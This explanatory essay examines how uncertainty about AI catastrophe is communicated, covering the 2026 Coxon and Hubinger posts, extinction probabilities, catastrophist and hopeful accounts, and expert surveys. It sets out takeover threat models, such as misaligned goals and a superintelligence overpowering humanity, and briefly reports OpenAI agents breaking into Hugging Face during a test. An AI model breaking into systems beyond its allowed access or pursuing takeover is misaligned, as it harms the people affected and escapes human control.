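# How uncertainty about AI outcomes is communicated, and whether emotional framing distorts risk analysis

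## What does it mean to state how uncertain we are about AI?

Communicating uncertainty about artificial intelligence means telling people how likely its possible outcomes are and how much anyone knows about that likelihood. This is unusually hard for advanced AI because some of the outcomes under discussion, including human extinction, have never happened, so nobody can count how often they occur. Researchers, companies and critics still make forecasts about them. Some give a probability, others use a word such as "could", and many write with open fear or enthusiasm. Relevant research covers both how people form and understand probabilities and how emotion affects the judgement of risk. An episode in September 2026 brought the two together in front of a very large audience.

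### The Coxon and Hubinger posts

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, which makes Claude. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, for about three years at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and then for a few months at Anthropic, according to an AFP report in The Standard, *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). Most of his thread appears in NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*. He accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself and of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...". He denied that this was a marketing stunt, claimed that senior colleagues soften their words for the press, and raised the possibility of a temporary ban on making models more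 capable.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems act as people intend) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He estimated the chance at more than 10% "within the next decade", as CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. In his view, Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person.

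He then qualified this, saying "I think the risk from present models is low," as quoted in Hindustan Times's *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'*. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Coxon made the same distinction on CNN. According to International Business Times, in *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he told the interviewer that current models carry no risk of extinction because they are not intelligent enough to outsmart people to that degree.

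The two men made different kinds of claim. Coxon reported what other people believe and gave no probability. A survey of laboratory staff could check his report, but it would not settle anything about extinction. Hubinger gave his own probability for one outcome, the death of all humans, within a decade that runs to 2036, whereas Coxon's ends around 2030. Financial Express, in *‘AI could kill all humans’*, noted that Anthropic had not officially assigned any such probability. Some of Hubinger's colleagues shared the general worry. Axios reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) that Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems too capable for people to check directly), wrote that AI could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", possibly within a few years. Marks also wrote that senior staff tend to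 be more concerned.

Coxon's announcement reached a much larger audience than two earlier departures from AI companies. The Associated Press reported that his posts reached more than 100 million "people" overnight (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). Other outlets counted views, which is safer because one user can account for several. Fortune (2026) put the total above 150 million views by 10 September. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, his post criticising its safety culture drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's departure from Anthropic in February 2026, with a warning that "the world is in peril", drew roughly one million (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

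Much of the argument that followed was about what Hubinger's 10% meant. The Axios article *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* described two readings. Inside an AI lab, such a figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside heard a safety alarm, as if Boeing's head of safety had told passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe and that Boeing did not know how to make it safe.

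### What kind of number is 10%?

A probability can describe a frequency or a credence. A frequency comes from counting events, such as the share of flights that end in a crash. A credence is a person's degree of belief expressed as a probability, and it can be about an event that has never occurred. Hubinger's figure and every other published probability of AI-caused extinction are credences. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who has put the danger at 10% to 20%, told CNN that people who offer such estimates are "just giving you their gut feeling", a remark that Axios quotes in *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

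Some critics conclude that nobody should state such numbers. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that a percentage implies expertise that does not exist. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND calls extinction forecasts "prophecies" in the Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026). We can define a credence without settling whether these critics are right.

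A second distinction is between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance. The same percentage can express either one. For example, the roll of a die is uncertain because of chance when everyone knows its faces, but also because of ignorance when nobody has seen them.

Two ten-sided dice can each have a 10% chance of coming up black on a single roll for different reasons. The first has one black face and nine white ones. The second is either all black or all white. Nobody has looked at it, but an observer with some indirect evidence gives a 10% credence to its being all black. Over ten rolls, the first die has about a 65% chance of coming up black at least once, because the probability of ten whites is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. For the second die, that chance stays at 10%, because every roll gives the same color. Looking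 at the second die would also move the observer's credence to 0% or 100%, while looking at the first would not change its odds.

Hubinger's estimate resembles the unseen die more than the known one. The uncertainty about whether researchers can build a superintelligence within ten years, and whether they can control it, comes mostly from what people do not yet know. The comparison is imperfect because the outcome also depends on accident and on decisions that governments and companies have not yet made. Even so, it shows that the two readings in Axios are compatible. Someone who has to roll the unseen die once, with everything at stake, faces a 10% chance of losing everything, and the risk is no less serious because the figure rests on ignorance. But that ignorance does make it sensible to examine the die before rolling. A speaker who says "10%" and means only that he cannot rule the outcome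 out is making a weaker statement than a credence, and a listener who interprets the figure as betting odds will infer more from it than the speaker meant.

"More than 10%" gives only a lower bound, so someone who believed the probability was 60% could truthfully write it.

Forecasters are usually checked for calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 10%, about one in ten occurs. This check needs many forecasts with known results, but extinction can happen at most once, and nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Survival would tell us very little about which forecaster was better. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of extinction by 2036, another gives 1%, and humanity is still alive then. The first gave survival a probability of 0.90 and the second 0.99, so the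 evidence favours the second by a factor of only 1.1. A good record on other questions can be a reason to trust a forecaster, but that requires an argument that skill at those questions carries over to this one.

Researchers call a person's stated probability of an AI catastrophe their p(doom). According to Axios, some people use "doom" to mean the death of every human, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Hubinger's definition is narrow, whereas Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given 25% for things going "really, really badly", which covers much more. Estimates also depend on different conditions. In lectures in November 2026, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, estimated that the chance of an AI takeover would be something like a coin flip if people built AI as fast as they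 could (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

The probability of an AI takeover is different from the probability of human extinction, because a takeover might not kill everyone. A conditional estimate also has to be weighted by the probability that its condition holds. In a hypothetical example, someone gives takeover a 50% chance on the fastest path and 10% on a slower one, and thinks the fastest path is 40% likely and the slower one 60%. Their overall probability of takeover is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 26%. Quoting only the 50% would nearly double their estimate.

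### Catastrophist and boosterish accounts

Forecasts usually reach the public as part of a larger story about what AI is and where it is going. The main claim of a catastrophist account is that AI may kill or permanently disempower humanity. The main claim of a boosterish account is that AI will bring very large benefits and that people should build it quickly. Both terms are meant neutrally here.

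Neither label depends on how high the probability is. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the death of everyone on the planet "the most likely outcome" in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. At Hubinger's lower bound, survival would be much more likely than extinction. Both accounts are catastrophist because extinction is the main claim in each.

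The same people may also give both kinds of account. *Behind the Curtain*, from Axios, describes laboratory employees who spend their evenings discussing how AI could cure cancer or destroy humankind. It also reports that the industry's own builders call its future "miraculous or apocalyptic", sometimes both at once. It would therefore be a mistake to sort speakers into two camps and suspect only one of letting emotion distort their forecasts. Hope can make forecasts of cures too high, fear can make forecasts of deaths too high, and a wish to stay calm can make either too low.

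### Where emotion can enter

Distortion occurs when feeling or tone changes a risk judgement and no change in the evidence warrants it. Fear alone does not meet that definition. Axios's reporters spoke with dozens of people inside the AI companies over several months and found them "increasingly spooked", but these people also see models before the public does. If a new model gives a researcher good reason to raise a risk estimate and also frightens the researcher, the estimate and the fear rise together without distortion. Distortion can occur in the forecaster's judgement, the wording of the forecast, or the audience's reading of it.

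Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, blames the forecasters' judgement. He describes a "religious energy" at OpenAI and especially at Anthropic, and argues that living in it will inevitably distort anyone's understanding of technical progress. His evidence is his own encounters and the agreement of friends who work elsewhere. He also has a stake in the question, because he supports openly released models and fears that alarm will bring restrictions on them. He concedes that many of these researchers foresaw AI's progress better than he did. His claim may be true, but a gap between the estimates of laboratory staff and outsiders would not establish it, because the two groups differ in what they have seen as well as in their mood. A test would need to compare people who have the same evidence but different feelings.

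Some people also suspected financial motives. They took Hubinger's post, which came weeks before an expected share offering, for fear marketing. Coxon told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had left before any of his Anthropic equity vested and had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. He still held equity in OpenAI, and in November, after ridicule on social media, he promised to donate its value to AI safety organisations. These facts are relevant to whether he was sincere, but a forecaster's sincerity and financial interests don't determine whether the forecast is right.

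Emotional framing means presenting a claim so that it expresses or arouses fear, hope, anger or calm while its factual content stays the same. "A greater than 10% chance that AI kills all humans" and "a less than 90% chance that AI does not" are the same forecast, but few readers would feel the same about them. In practice, changing the tone often changes the content too. Lambert, who thinks extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, credits Hubinger for writing "kill all humans", because many people in the field write "existential risk" and mean quite different things by it. Hubinger's phrase is the most frightening in the exchange, but also among the most exact. Marks's phrase, "similarly bad outcomes", is gentler but doesn't specify which outcomes he means.

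Finally, readers add their own feelings to a forecast. The writer Cal Newport titled his response *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, which recast a forecast as a threat. A Fortune reporter wrote that such posts leave the public unsettled and anxious, and Gold cites the engineer Bryan Cantrill's complaint that technologists who publish such claims are irresponsibly spreading fear. These are individual impressions, and none of the writers measured what probability ordinary readers took away from Hubinger's post or whether they noticed that it concerned future systems.

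The size of Coxon's audience is weak evidence about how much his tone mattered or how credible he is. Axios attributed the reaction to "tone and timing", but a single episode cannot show how much each contributed. Coxon's language was more dramatic than Leike's, but much else had changed since 2024. Public opinion had turned against data centres, OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July, and a senior colleague still at Anthropic publicly backed Coxon with a numerical estimate. Lichtenberg also points to what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep encountering it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's reach does not make him more credible than Sharma, who said something similar to about a hundredth of the audience.

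Evidence about one of the three places therefore doesn't settle the other two. A forecaster may reach an estimate calmly and then choose alarming words to make people listen. Another may be very frightened and publish only a percentage. A reader may panic at an accurate, plainly worded forecast, or dismiss one that ought to cause concern. In November Coxon told AFP that he was "scared about the state of the world", which is good evidence that he was afraid, but not that fear had raised his estimate. Even if a survey found that millions of people had misread Hubinger's post, his 10% could still be too high, too low or about right.

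The same applies to reassurance. The Los Angeles Times column answered the extinction warnings with a flat "No", arguing that people remain in control of the systems and are the ones to worry about. That is also a forecast about machines that do not exist yet, and any relief a reader feels has no bearing on whether it is correct.

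## How do catastrophist and boosterish accounts present what cannot be predicted?

Most people who write about advanced AI admit that they cannot predict its course in detail, but they are still certain about some part of it. Catastrophists are sure that it will lead to disaster but don't claim to know how. Boosters are sure that progress will continue, and they treat disaster as a problem that someone will solve along the way.

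### An unknown path to a known end

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods, everyone on Earth will die. Soares has put the probability above 95%, and Yudkowsky has put it at 99.5%. Soares is sure enough to object to the word "risk". *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, argues that the only question that matters about such a book is whether its claim is correct.

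Yudkowsky and Soares also say there is a good deal they don't know. Their introduction is titled "Hard Calls and Easy Calls", a phrase they repeat in its online supplement, *Resources for Introduction*. A hard call is a prediction that nobody can make reliably, such as when someone will build a superintelligence. An easy call follows from general knowledge even when the details cannot be predicted. For example, nobody can say where each molecule of an ice cube will end up in a cup of hot tea, but everyone knows that the ice will melt. Yudkowsky has long made the same point with the example of a chess beginner, who cannot predict a grandmaster's moves but can predict who will win.

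In the book, human extinction is the easy call. The argument for it has roughly five steps:

1. Companies grow AI systems through training instead of writing them line by line, so nobody directly chooses what a system ends up pursuing.
2. A very capable system will therefore have goals that differ from the ones its makers intended. Which goals is a hard call.
3. Almost any such goals, pursued far enough, would use up resources that people need to live, or give the system a reason to remove people who might interfere.
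4. A superintelligence would win the resulting conflict. How it would win is a hard call.
5. Engineers would get no second attempt, because the first failure would kill everyone who could learn from it.

We can write the inference as a sum over all the paths that history might take once a superintelligence exists:

P(extinction) = Σ P(path) × P(extinction | path)

Ignorance of which path history will take does not matter if extinction is nearly certain on every path. If some paths, with a combined probability of w, lead to survival and all the others lead to extinction, the probability of extinction is 1 − w, and a figure above 95% requires w to be below 5%. Defending such a figure therefore requires showing that almost every path leads to extinction, and ignorance of the path cannot help show that.

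The main objection is that an endpoint is predictable only if we know the forces that lead to it. We can predict that ice will melt in hot tea because people have observed countless times that heat flows from hot things to cold ones. Nobody could predict whether an ice cube would melt in a liquid of unknown temperature. In chess, the standard rating formula implies that a player rated 400 points above an opponent will score about 91% of the available points, and a player rated 800 points above about 99%. Those ratings summarise games that people have played, and the rules fix what each side is trying to do. Nobody has competed against a superintelligence, and people disagree about what it would be trying to do.

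Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that some of the forces are known. Whatever goal a system has, it will usually achieve more of it if it has more resources and nobody switches it off. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence. The answer is strongest for the fourth step, because a system that opposes humanity and is far more capable than all of it would win almost by definition. It is weaker for the second and third, because training might produce goals that are wrong in many ways but still leave people alive, or systems that do not pursue any goal far enough to threaten anyone. The claimed 95% depends on ruling out nearly all such cases, which the ice and chess examples do not help to do.

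The book's title is also a conditional. The book predicts what would happen if someone built a superintelligence by present methods, and its authors campaign to stop that. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, warn that such scenarios can undergo what the philosopher Alfred Nordmann calls a "radical foreshortening of the conditional", in which the "if" drops away and the "then" starts to look like a fact. They found many bold claims with little support in those papers, and argue that such futures can be neither proven nor disproven, only judged for plausibility. Their sample excludes books, so they did not assess this one. Some steps in the book's argument can be tested, since researchers can check whether the systems they train today acquire goals that nobody intended.

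### Where hopeful accounts put their certainty

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen put his faith in technology and markets. "We have the tools, the systems, the ideas," he wrote in the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), which his firm, a16z, published. He thinks the world's population can "quite easily" grow to 50 billion and then spread to other planets, and Jones (2023) observed in *Fortune* that he treats this as a matter of when, not if. He describes markets and innovation as a machine that "spirals continuously upward", without mentioning past market crashes.

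Andreessen's main hedge about AI is that it can save lives "if we let it", a line quoted in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023). That condition depends on other people, so it leaves obstruction as the only way for AI to fail. Under the manifesto's heading "Not Utopia, But Close Enough", he says he is not a utopian, because he accepts people as they are. He makes no such concession about machines, and claims that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology creates. No disaster could count against that claim, because he could always call for more technology.

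In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is more careful. The singularity is the point when technology exceeds human abilities and starts to transform life very quickly. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who helped popularise the term, expected AI to reach human-level intelligence around 2029 and people to merge with computers around 2045, according to Fortune (2026). Altman wrote that 2026 "will likely" bring systems that can work out novel insights and that 2027 "may" bring robots that can do tasks in the real world. He is vaguer about 2035, by when people will "maybe" have solved high-energy physics one year and begun colonising space the next.

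Those hedges are all about dates and particular inventions. Altman does not hedge about the overall direction. He writes that the takeoff "has started", that the gains to quality of life "will be enormous", and that technological progress "will keep accelerating". Like Yudkowsky and Soares, he treats the path as uncertain and the outcome as certain, so the same objection applies. His main reason for confidence is that progress so far has followed "one smooth curve", but extending a curve does not show what has caused the progress or whether those causes will last.

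He does mention that things could go wrong. Near the end, he says the best path forward is to solve the alignment problem, by which he means robustly guaranteeing that AI systems act on what people want over the long term, and then to make superintelligence cheap and widely available. Nobody has solved the alignment problem yet, so the enormous gains he promised many paragraphs earlier depend on a condition he didn't mention there. He never describes what would happen if nobody solved it. He expects some things to "go really wrong" but trusts society to learn and adapt. In their fifth step, Yudkowsky and Soares deny that society would get the chance to do so.

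In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei described what a world with powerful AI might look like if everything went right, and he called his forecasts guesses. The central one is that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He did not assume that intelligence can speed up everything, because experiments take time, data may be scarce, and laws and habits change slowly. He was least confident about peace and government, where he saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy. His biology forecast is easier to check than Altman's or Andreessen's forecasts because it has a quantity, a period and a starting point. But the essay gives no probability that everything will go right, and it leaves out the 25% chance he has given elsewhere of things going "really, really badly".

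### Do both camps take AI's power for granted?

Some critics think the hopeful and fearful accounts have too much in common. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) noted that both sides believe AI is vastly powerful and will determine civilisation's fate. It also noted that a separate group, many of them academics, dismissed both views as "AI hype". A headline in New Lines Magazine called hype and panic two sides of the same coin.

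According to a Religion News Service article on *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that a story in which AI destroys humanity can assure boosters that the technology is powerful and worth investing in. After the Coxon and Hubinger posts, the science writer Philip Ball argued in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) that the proper reply to people like them concerns "not the numbers or probabilities, but the framing".

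In his view, the AI industry has set the terms of the debate by promoting a myth of brilliant men who build things nobody else can understand. He also cites Bender's complaint about how the news media establish who counts as an expert.

These critics are plainly right that both camps assume AI will become very powerful. But that assumption may still be true. Two doctors who disagree about whether a drug will cure a patient or kill him both assume that it is potent, and their agreement does not show that the drug has no effect. The critics need evidence about AI to show that it will not become so powerful.

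Ball's point about expertise is more useful. Someone who knows how to train a model is not necessarily an expert on whether a future system could overpower a society. That is a good reason to give Hubinger's 10% less authority than a television presenter stunned by it might. The same reasoning applies equally to Altman's promises, but it does not settle the actual probability.

Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), disputes the premise directly. He writes of superintelligent machines, "We don't even know if they're possible," but he puts this under a heading stating that Anthropic and OpenAI can't create them, which is a much stronger claim. If nobody knows how to build something, then nobody has a finished plan, but the companies may still find one. He also predicts that many innovations will be needed and that scaling up language models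 will not be enough, but he offers little evidence for either prediction in the essay. His claim that the pursuit of superintelligence leads companies to run reckless experiments does not depend on these predictions.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave a fuller argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to change how they work before they can benefit from an invention. Factories took around forty years to reorganise around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish AI's intelligence from its power, meaning its ability to change the world, and argue that people can limit its power even as its intelligence grows. They regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative, in the sense that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero, and recommend building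 a society that can absorb many kinds of shock.

Their certainty rests on history, which others can at least inspect. But that history involves tools that people had to install, so it is weaker evidence about AI systems that might do some of the installation themselves. Slow adoption across the economy also does not prevent accidents inside a laboratory. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had adopted them.

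### Who has to prove the point?

When nobody can give a reliable probability, people often argue about who must prove their case. Andreessen puts the burden of proof on those who warn of disaster. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) reconstructs his reasoning from a podcast interview: extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, the claim that AI will destroy humanity is extraordinary and cannot be tested, and companies may therefore go ahead.

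In the manifesto, he also attacks the Precautionary Principle, the idea that society should guard against a serious harm without waiting for proof that it will happen. Any slowing of AI "will cost lives", he writes in a passage quoted by 404 Media, and preventing an AI that would have saved people is "a form of murder". But the lives AI might save are as hypothetical as the deaths in a catastrophist account. In *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials* (2023), Meyer asked about the lives that AI could "just as theoretically end". If extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof, the murder charge needs it too, because it depends on the abilities of a machine nobody has built.

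Other writers put the burden of proof on the people building AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes as thezvi, replied to Altman in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that "the default is for everything to be not fine". On that view, Altman has to show why the default will not happen. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) argues more mildly that people should hear Soares out if there is "even a chance" that he is right. This is easy to accept because listening takes so little effort, but a worldwide ban would need a stronger argument.

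*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) makes a more formal case for caution. It considers the hope that a superintelligence would discover moral truths and therefore treat people well. Nobody can be sure that this hope is mistaken, so it should lower one's estimate of the risk, but not to zero. For example, if someone would otherwise put the risk at 20%, and gives the hope a 50% chance of being right, their estimate falls to 10%. With a 99.9% chance, it falls to 0.02%. Both estimates are above zero, but they might justify very different policies. The paper denies that this is a version of Pascal's Wager, in which even a tiny probability of an enormous loss outweighs every other consideration.

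Suppose that waiting would remove the risk of catastrophe entirely. Waiting is then worthwhile if p × L is greater than C, where p is the probability of catastrophe if building continues, L is the loss and C is the cost of waiting. Someone who treats p as zero until there is proof will build. Someone who treats any p above zero as enough, because L is so large, will wait. Neither knows p, so each uses a rule about the burden of proof in its place. The first rule excludes all evidence short of proof, while the second would forbid almost anything that someone could imagine ending fatally.

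Extinction is irreversible, which is a good reason to demand more from the builders than from their critics. But deaths from a disease that AI might have cured are also irreversible, and a pause might fail to remove the risk. Both sides have to make rough estimates of p, C and how much waiting would help.

Yudkowsky has drawn opposite conclusions from the same ignorance. When he was young he wrote, "I don’t know what the Singularity will do with us," and conceded that it might take people apart for spare atoms. In a passage quoted by Arc, he said that if it came down to "Us or Them", he was with "Them". He later decided that a superintelligence without human values would kill everyone by default, and has since campaigned against building one. He still could not predict in detail what it would do, but his belief about the default outcome had changed.

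Critics sometimes use the record of past prophecies to decide who bears the burden of proof. An essay from the Social Science Research Council cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for apocalyptic events. The list is good evidence that people predict the end of the world too readily, and a reason to start out sceptical. But if a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be alive to read the list, so we can learn little about a particular danger from the absence of a correct prediction.

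### What the two sides actually disagree about

Koçak and her colleagues tried to find the sources of such disagreements systematically, using 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast released between 2018 and March 2026. Two language models independently summarised what each guest had said about the risks and effects of AI, then broke it down into conclusions and the premises behind them. A third model compared their work and made the final decision.

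The models sorted premises into five types: definitions, claims about present or past facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, and value judgements. They also filled in premises that speakers had left unstated. They then paired hopeful conclusions with pessimistic ones on the same topic, checked whether one person could hold both, and looked for the premises on which incompatible pairs differed. A disagreement counted as a "root" if settling another disagreement would not resolve it.

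On existential risk there were 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions, which gave 9,182 pairs after the researchers excluded those from a single speaker. The models judged 82% of the pairs incompatible, compared with 37% for jobs and 26% for human relationships. The root disagreements about existential risk were mostly about causes and forecasts:

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises in the paired arguments |
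|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present or past fact | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value judgement | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Definitions accounted for the remaining 4% or so. Values mattered more in arguments about AI companions, where the question is often what makes a good relationship. On existential risk, Koçak and colleagues found little sign that only one side cares about human survival. Optimists and pessimists on the same topic used similar mixes of premises, although pessimists gave slightly more of them.

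Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, both treat extinction as unacceptable. In the models' analysis, they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AI systems could contain rogue ones, and whether the usual history of countermeasures applies to a mistake that allows no second chance. Andreessen and Yudkowsky disagree instead about whether arguments for existential risk are testable and coherent.

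The percentages are best treated as approximate. Two doctoral students reviewed 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they checked only the extraction, not the later sorting of disagreements into types. The types are also not sharply separated. For example, the researchers classify Yampolskiy's claim that existential risks allow no second chance as a fact, although it is partly a prediction about how a failure would unfold. They also acknowledge that their scheme has no category for disputes about what counts as good evidence, so it may miss some of what people are doing when they argue over the burden of proof.

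The small share for definitions may also be an undercount, because speakers left about 40% of their definitional premises unstated and the models had to infer them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) documents the confusion in written work. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who warns of the danger, appears to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms in one article. Joy Buolamwini, who criticises the focus on existential risk, moves between lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence without clearly separating them. People who use such terms differently can seem to disagree about a forecast when they are forecasting different things.

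## How much do estimates of AI catastrophe depend on who is asked and how?

Surveys can reduce that confusion by asking everyone the same question. AI Impacts, a research organisation, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Each time, their median estimate of the chance that AI leads to human extinction or something similar has been 5% or 10%. Other groups have given medians from 0.1% to about 50%. Some of that range is real disagreement, and the rest comes from differences in what people had to estimate and how they had to answer. The two are hard to separate because most surveys differ in several ways at once.

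### Similar questions, different answers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known edition of the survey, from 2023. The 2,778 researchers who responded, about 15% of those contacted, had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. Each was randomly assigned one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

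| Probability requested | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities. A writer can therefore report the same answers as a 5% risk, using the median, or a 16% risk, using the mean.

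The second row of the table should not have higher estimates than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to this outcome. Each person saw only one wording, so nobody contradicted themselves, but random assignment makes the groups comparable. The gap of 3.2 points between the means is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 2022 survey had the same pattern, with means of 15.7% and 20.5%. A plausible explanation is that naming a particular danger makes it easier to imagine.

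Grace and colleagues also asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist one day, and to divide 100% among its possible effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9%. Assuming such powerful AI will exist should raise the estimate of anyone who thinks more capable AI is more dangerous, yet this was the lowest mean of the four. Perhaps people assign less probability to catastrophe when they also have to assign probabilities to other outcomes.

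Forecasts of when AI will overtake people vary even more with the wording. Grace and colleagues defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They defined "full automation of labour" as the point when machines could do the same for every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. But in the combined forecast, the first had a 50% chance of happening by 2047, and the second reached 50% only by 2116.

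Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the 69-year gap. They told only the people answering about tasks to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people answering about occupations first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and some may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines instead of when the machines would be possible.

Another change of format had a large effect. Some respondents named the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for fixed years, and their combined answers put the 50% date 34 years away. These dates also depend on choices made after the survey, because the researchers fit a curve to three points from each person and then average the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse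 survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement. If a change of format can double the forecast time to high-level machine intelligence, readers should not give much weight to a difference between 5% and 10% in the risk of extinction.

### Did researchers become twice as worried?

AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. It sent 19,874 invitations, received replies from about 10% of the researchers and analysed 1,580 responses, according to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). On the general question about future AI advances, the median estimate rose from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

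The doubled median probably exaggerates the change. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on which of the three questions they saw. In the new survey, 51% did across the three questions combined. If most people answer in round numbers, the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a rise of a few percentage points takes the share answering at least 10% past half. The combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence also moved from 2047 to 2042, but the forecast for full automation of labour was still 56 years later, in 2098.

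Hubinger's figure of more than 10% was his estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. The new median comes from a broader AI Impacts question, which has no deadline and includes disempowerment that leaves people alive. A researcher could therefore answer 10% to AI Impacts and still think Hubinger's estimate is far too high.

Another 10% estimate is for a much smaller disaster. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts consulted by the MIT AI Risk Initiative gave that probability to AI causing, without more safeguards from developers, over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses within five years. A financial loss alone could meet that definition.

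In the newest AI Impacts survey, the quartiles for the probability of AI catastrophe were 1%, 10% and 25%, according to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* Hanania's conclusion that the field "can't agree on anything" is an overstatement, since at least three-quarters of the respondents gave a probability of 1% or more, and 72% wanted more research on AI safety. They did disagree about whether AI should progress faster. When asked what pace of global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 34% slower and 29% the current pace.

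Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports on a later survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Opinion may have shifted after the incidents of 2026, but asking about stopping frontier development is also different from asking which pace would make someone most optimistic.

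Researchers who estimate the chance of extinction when asked may not raise the subject themselves. Portfolio describes a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open question. This is compatible with the estimates researchers give when asked directly, because someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something more likely. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% thought that AI's role in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals.

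### Who answers?

Some researchers object to the survey's questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complained that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that some required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

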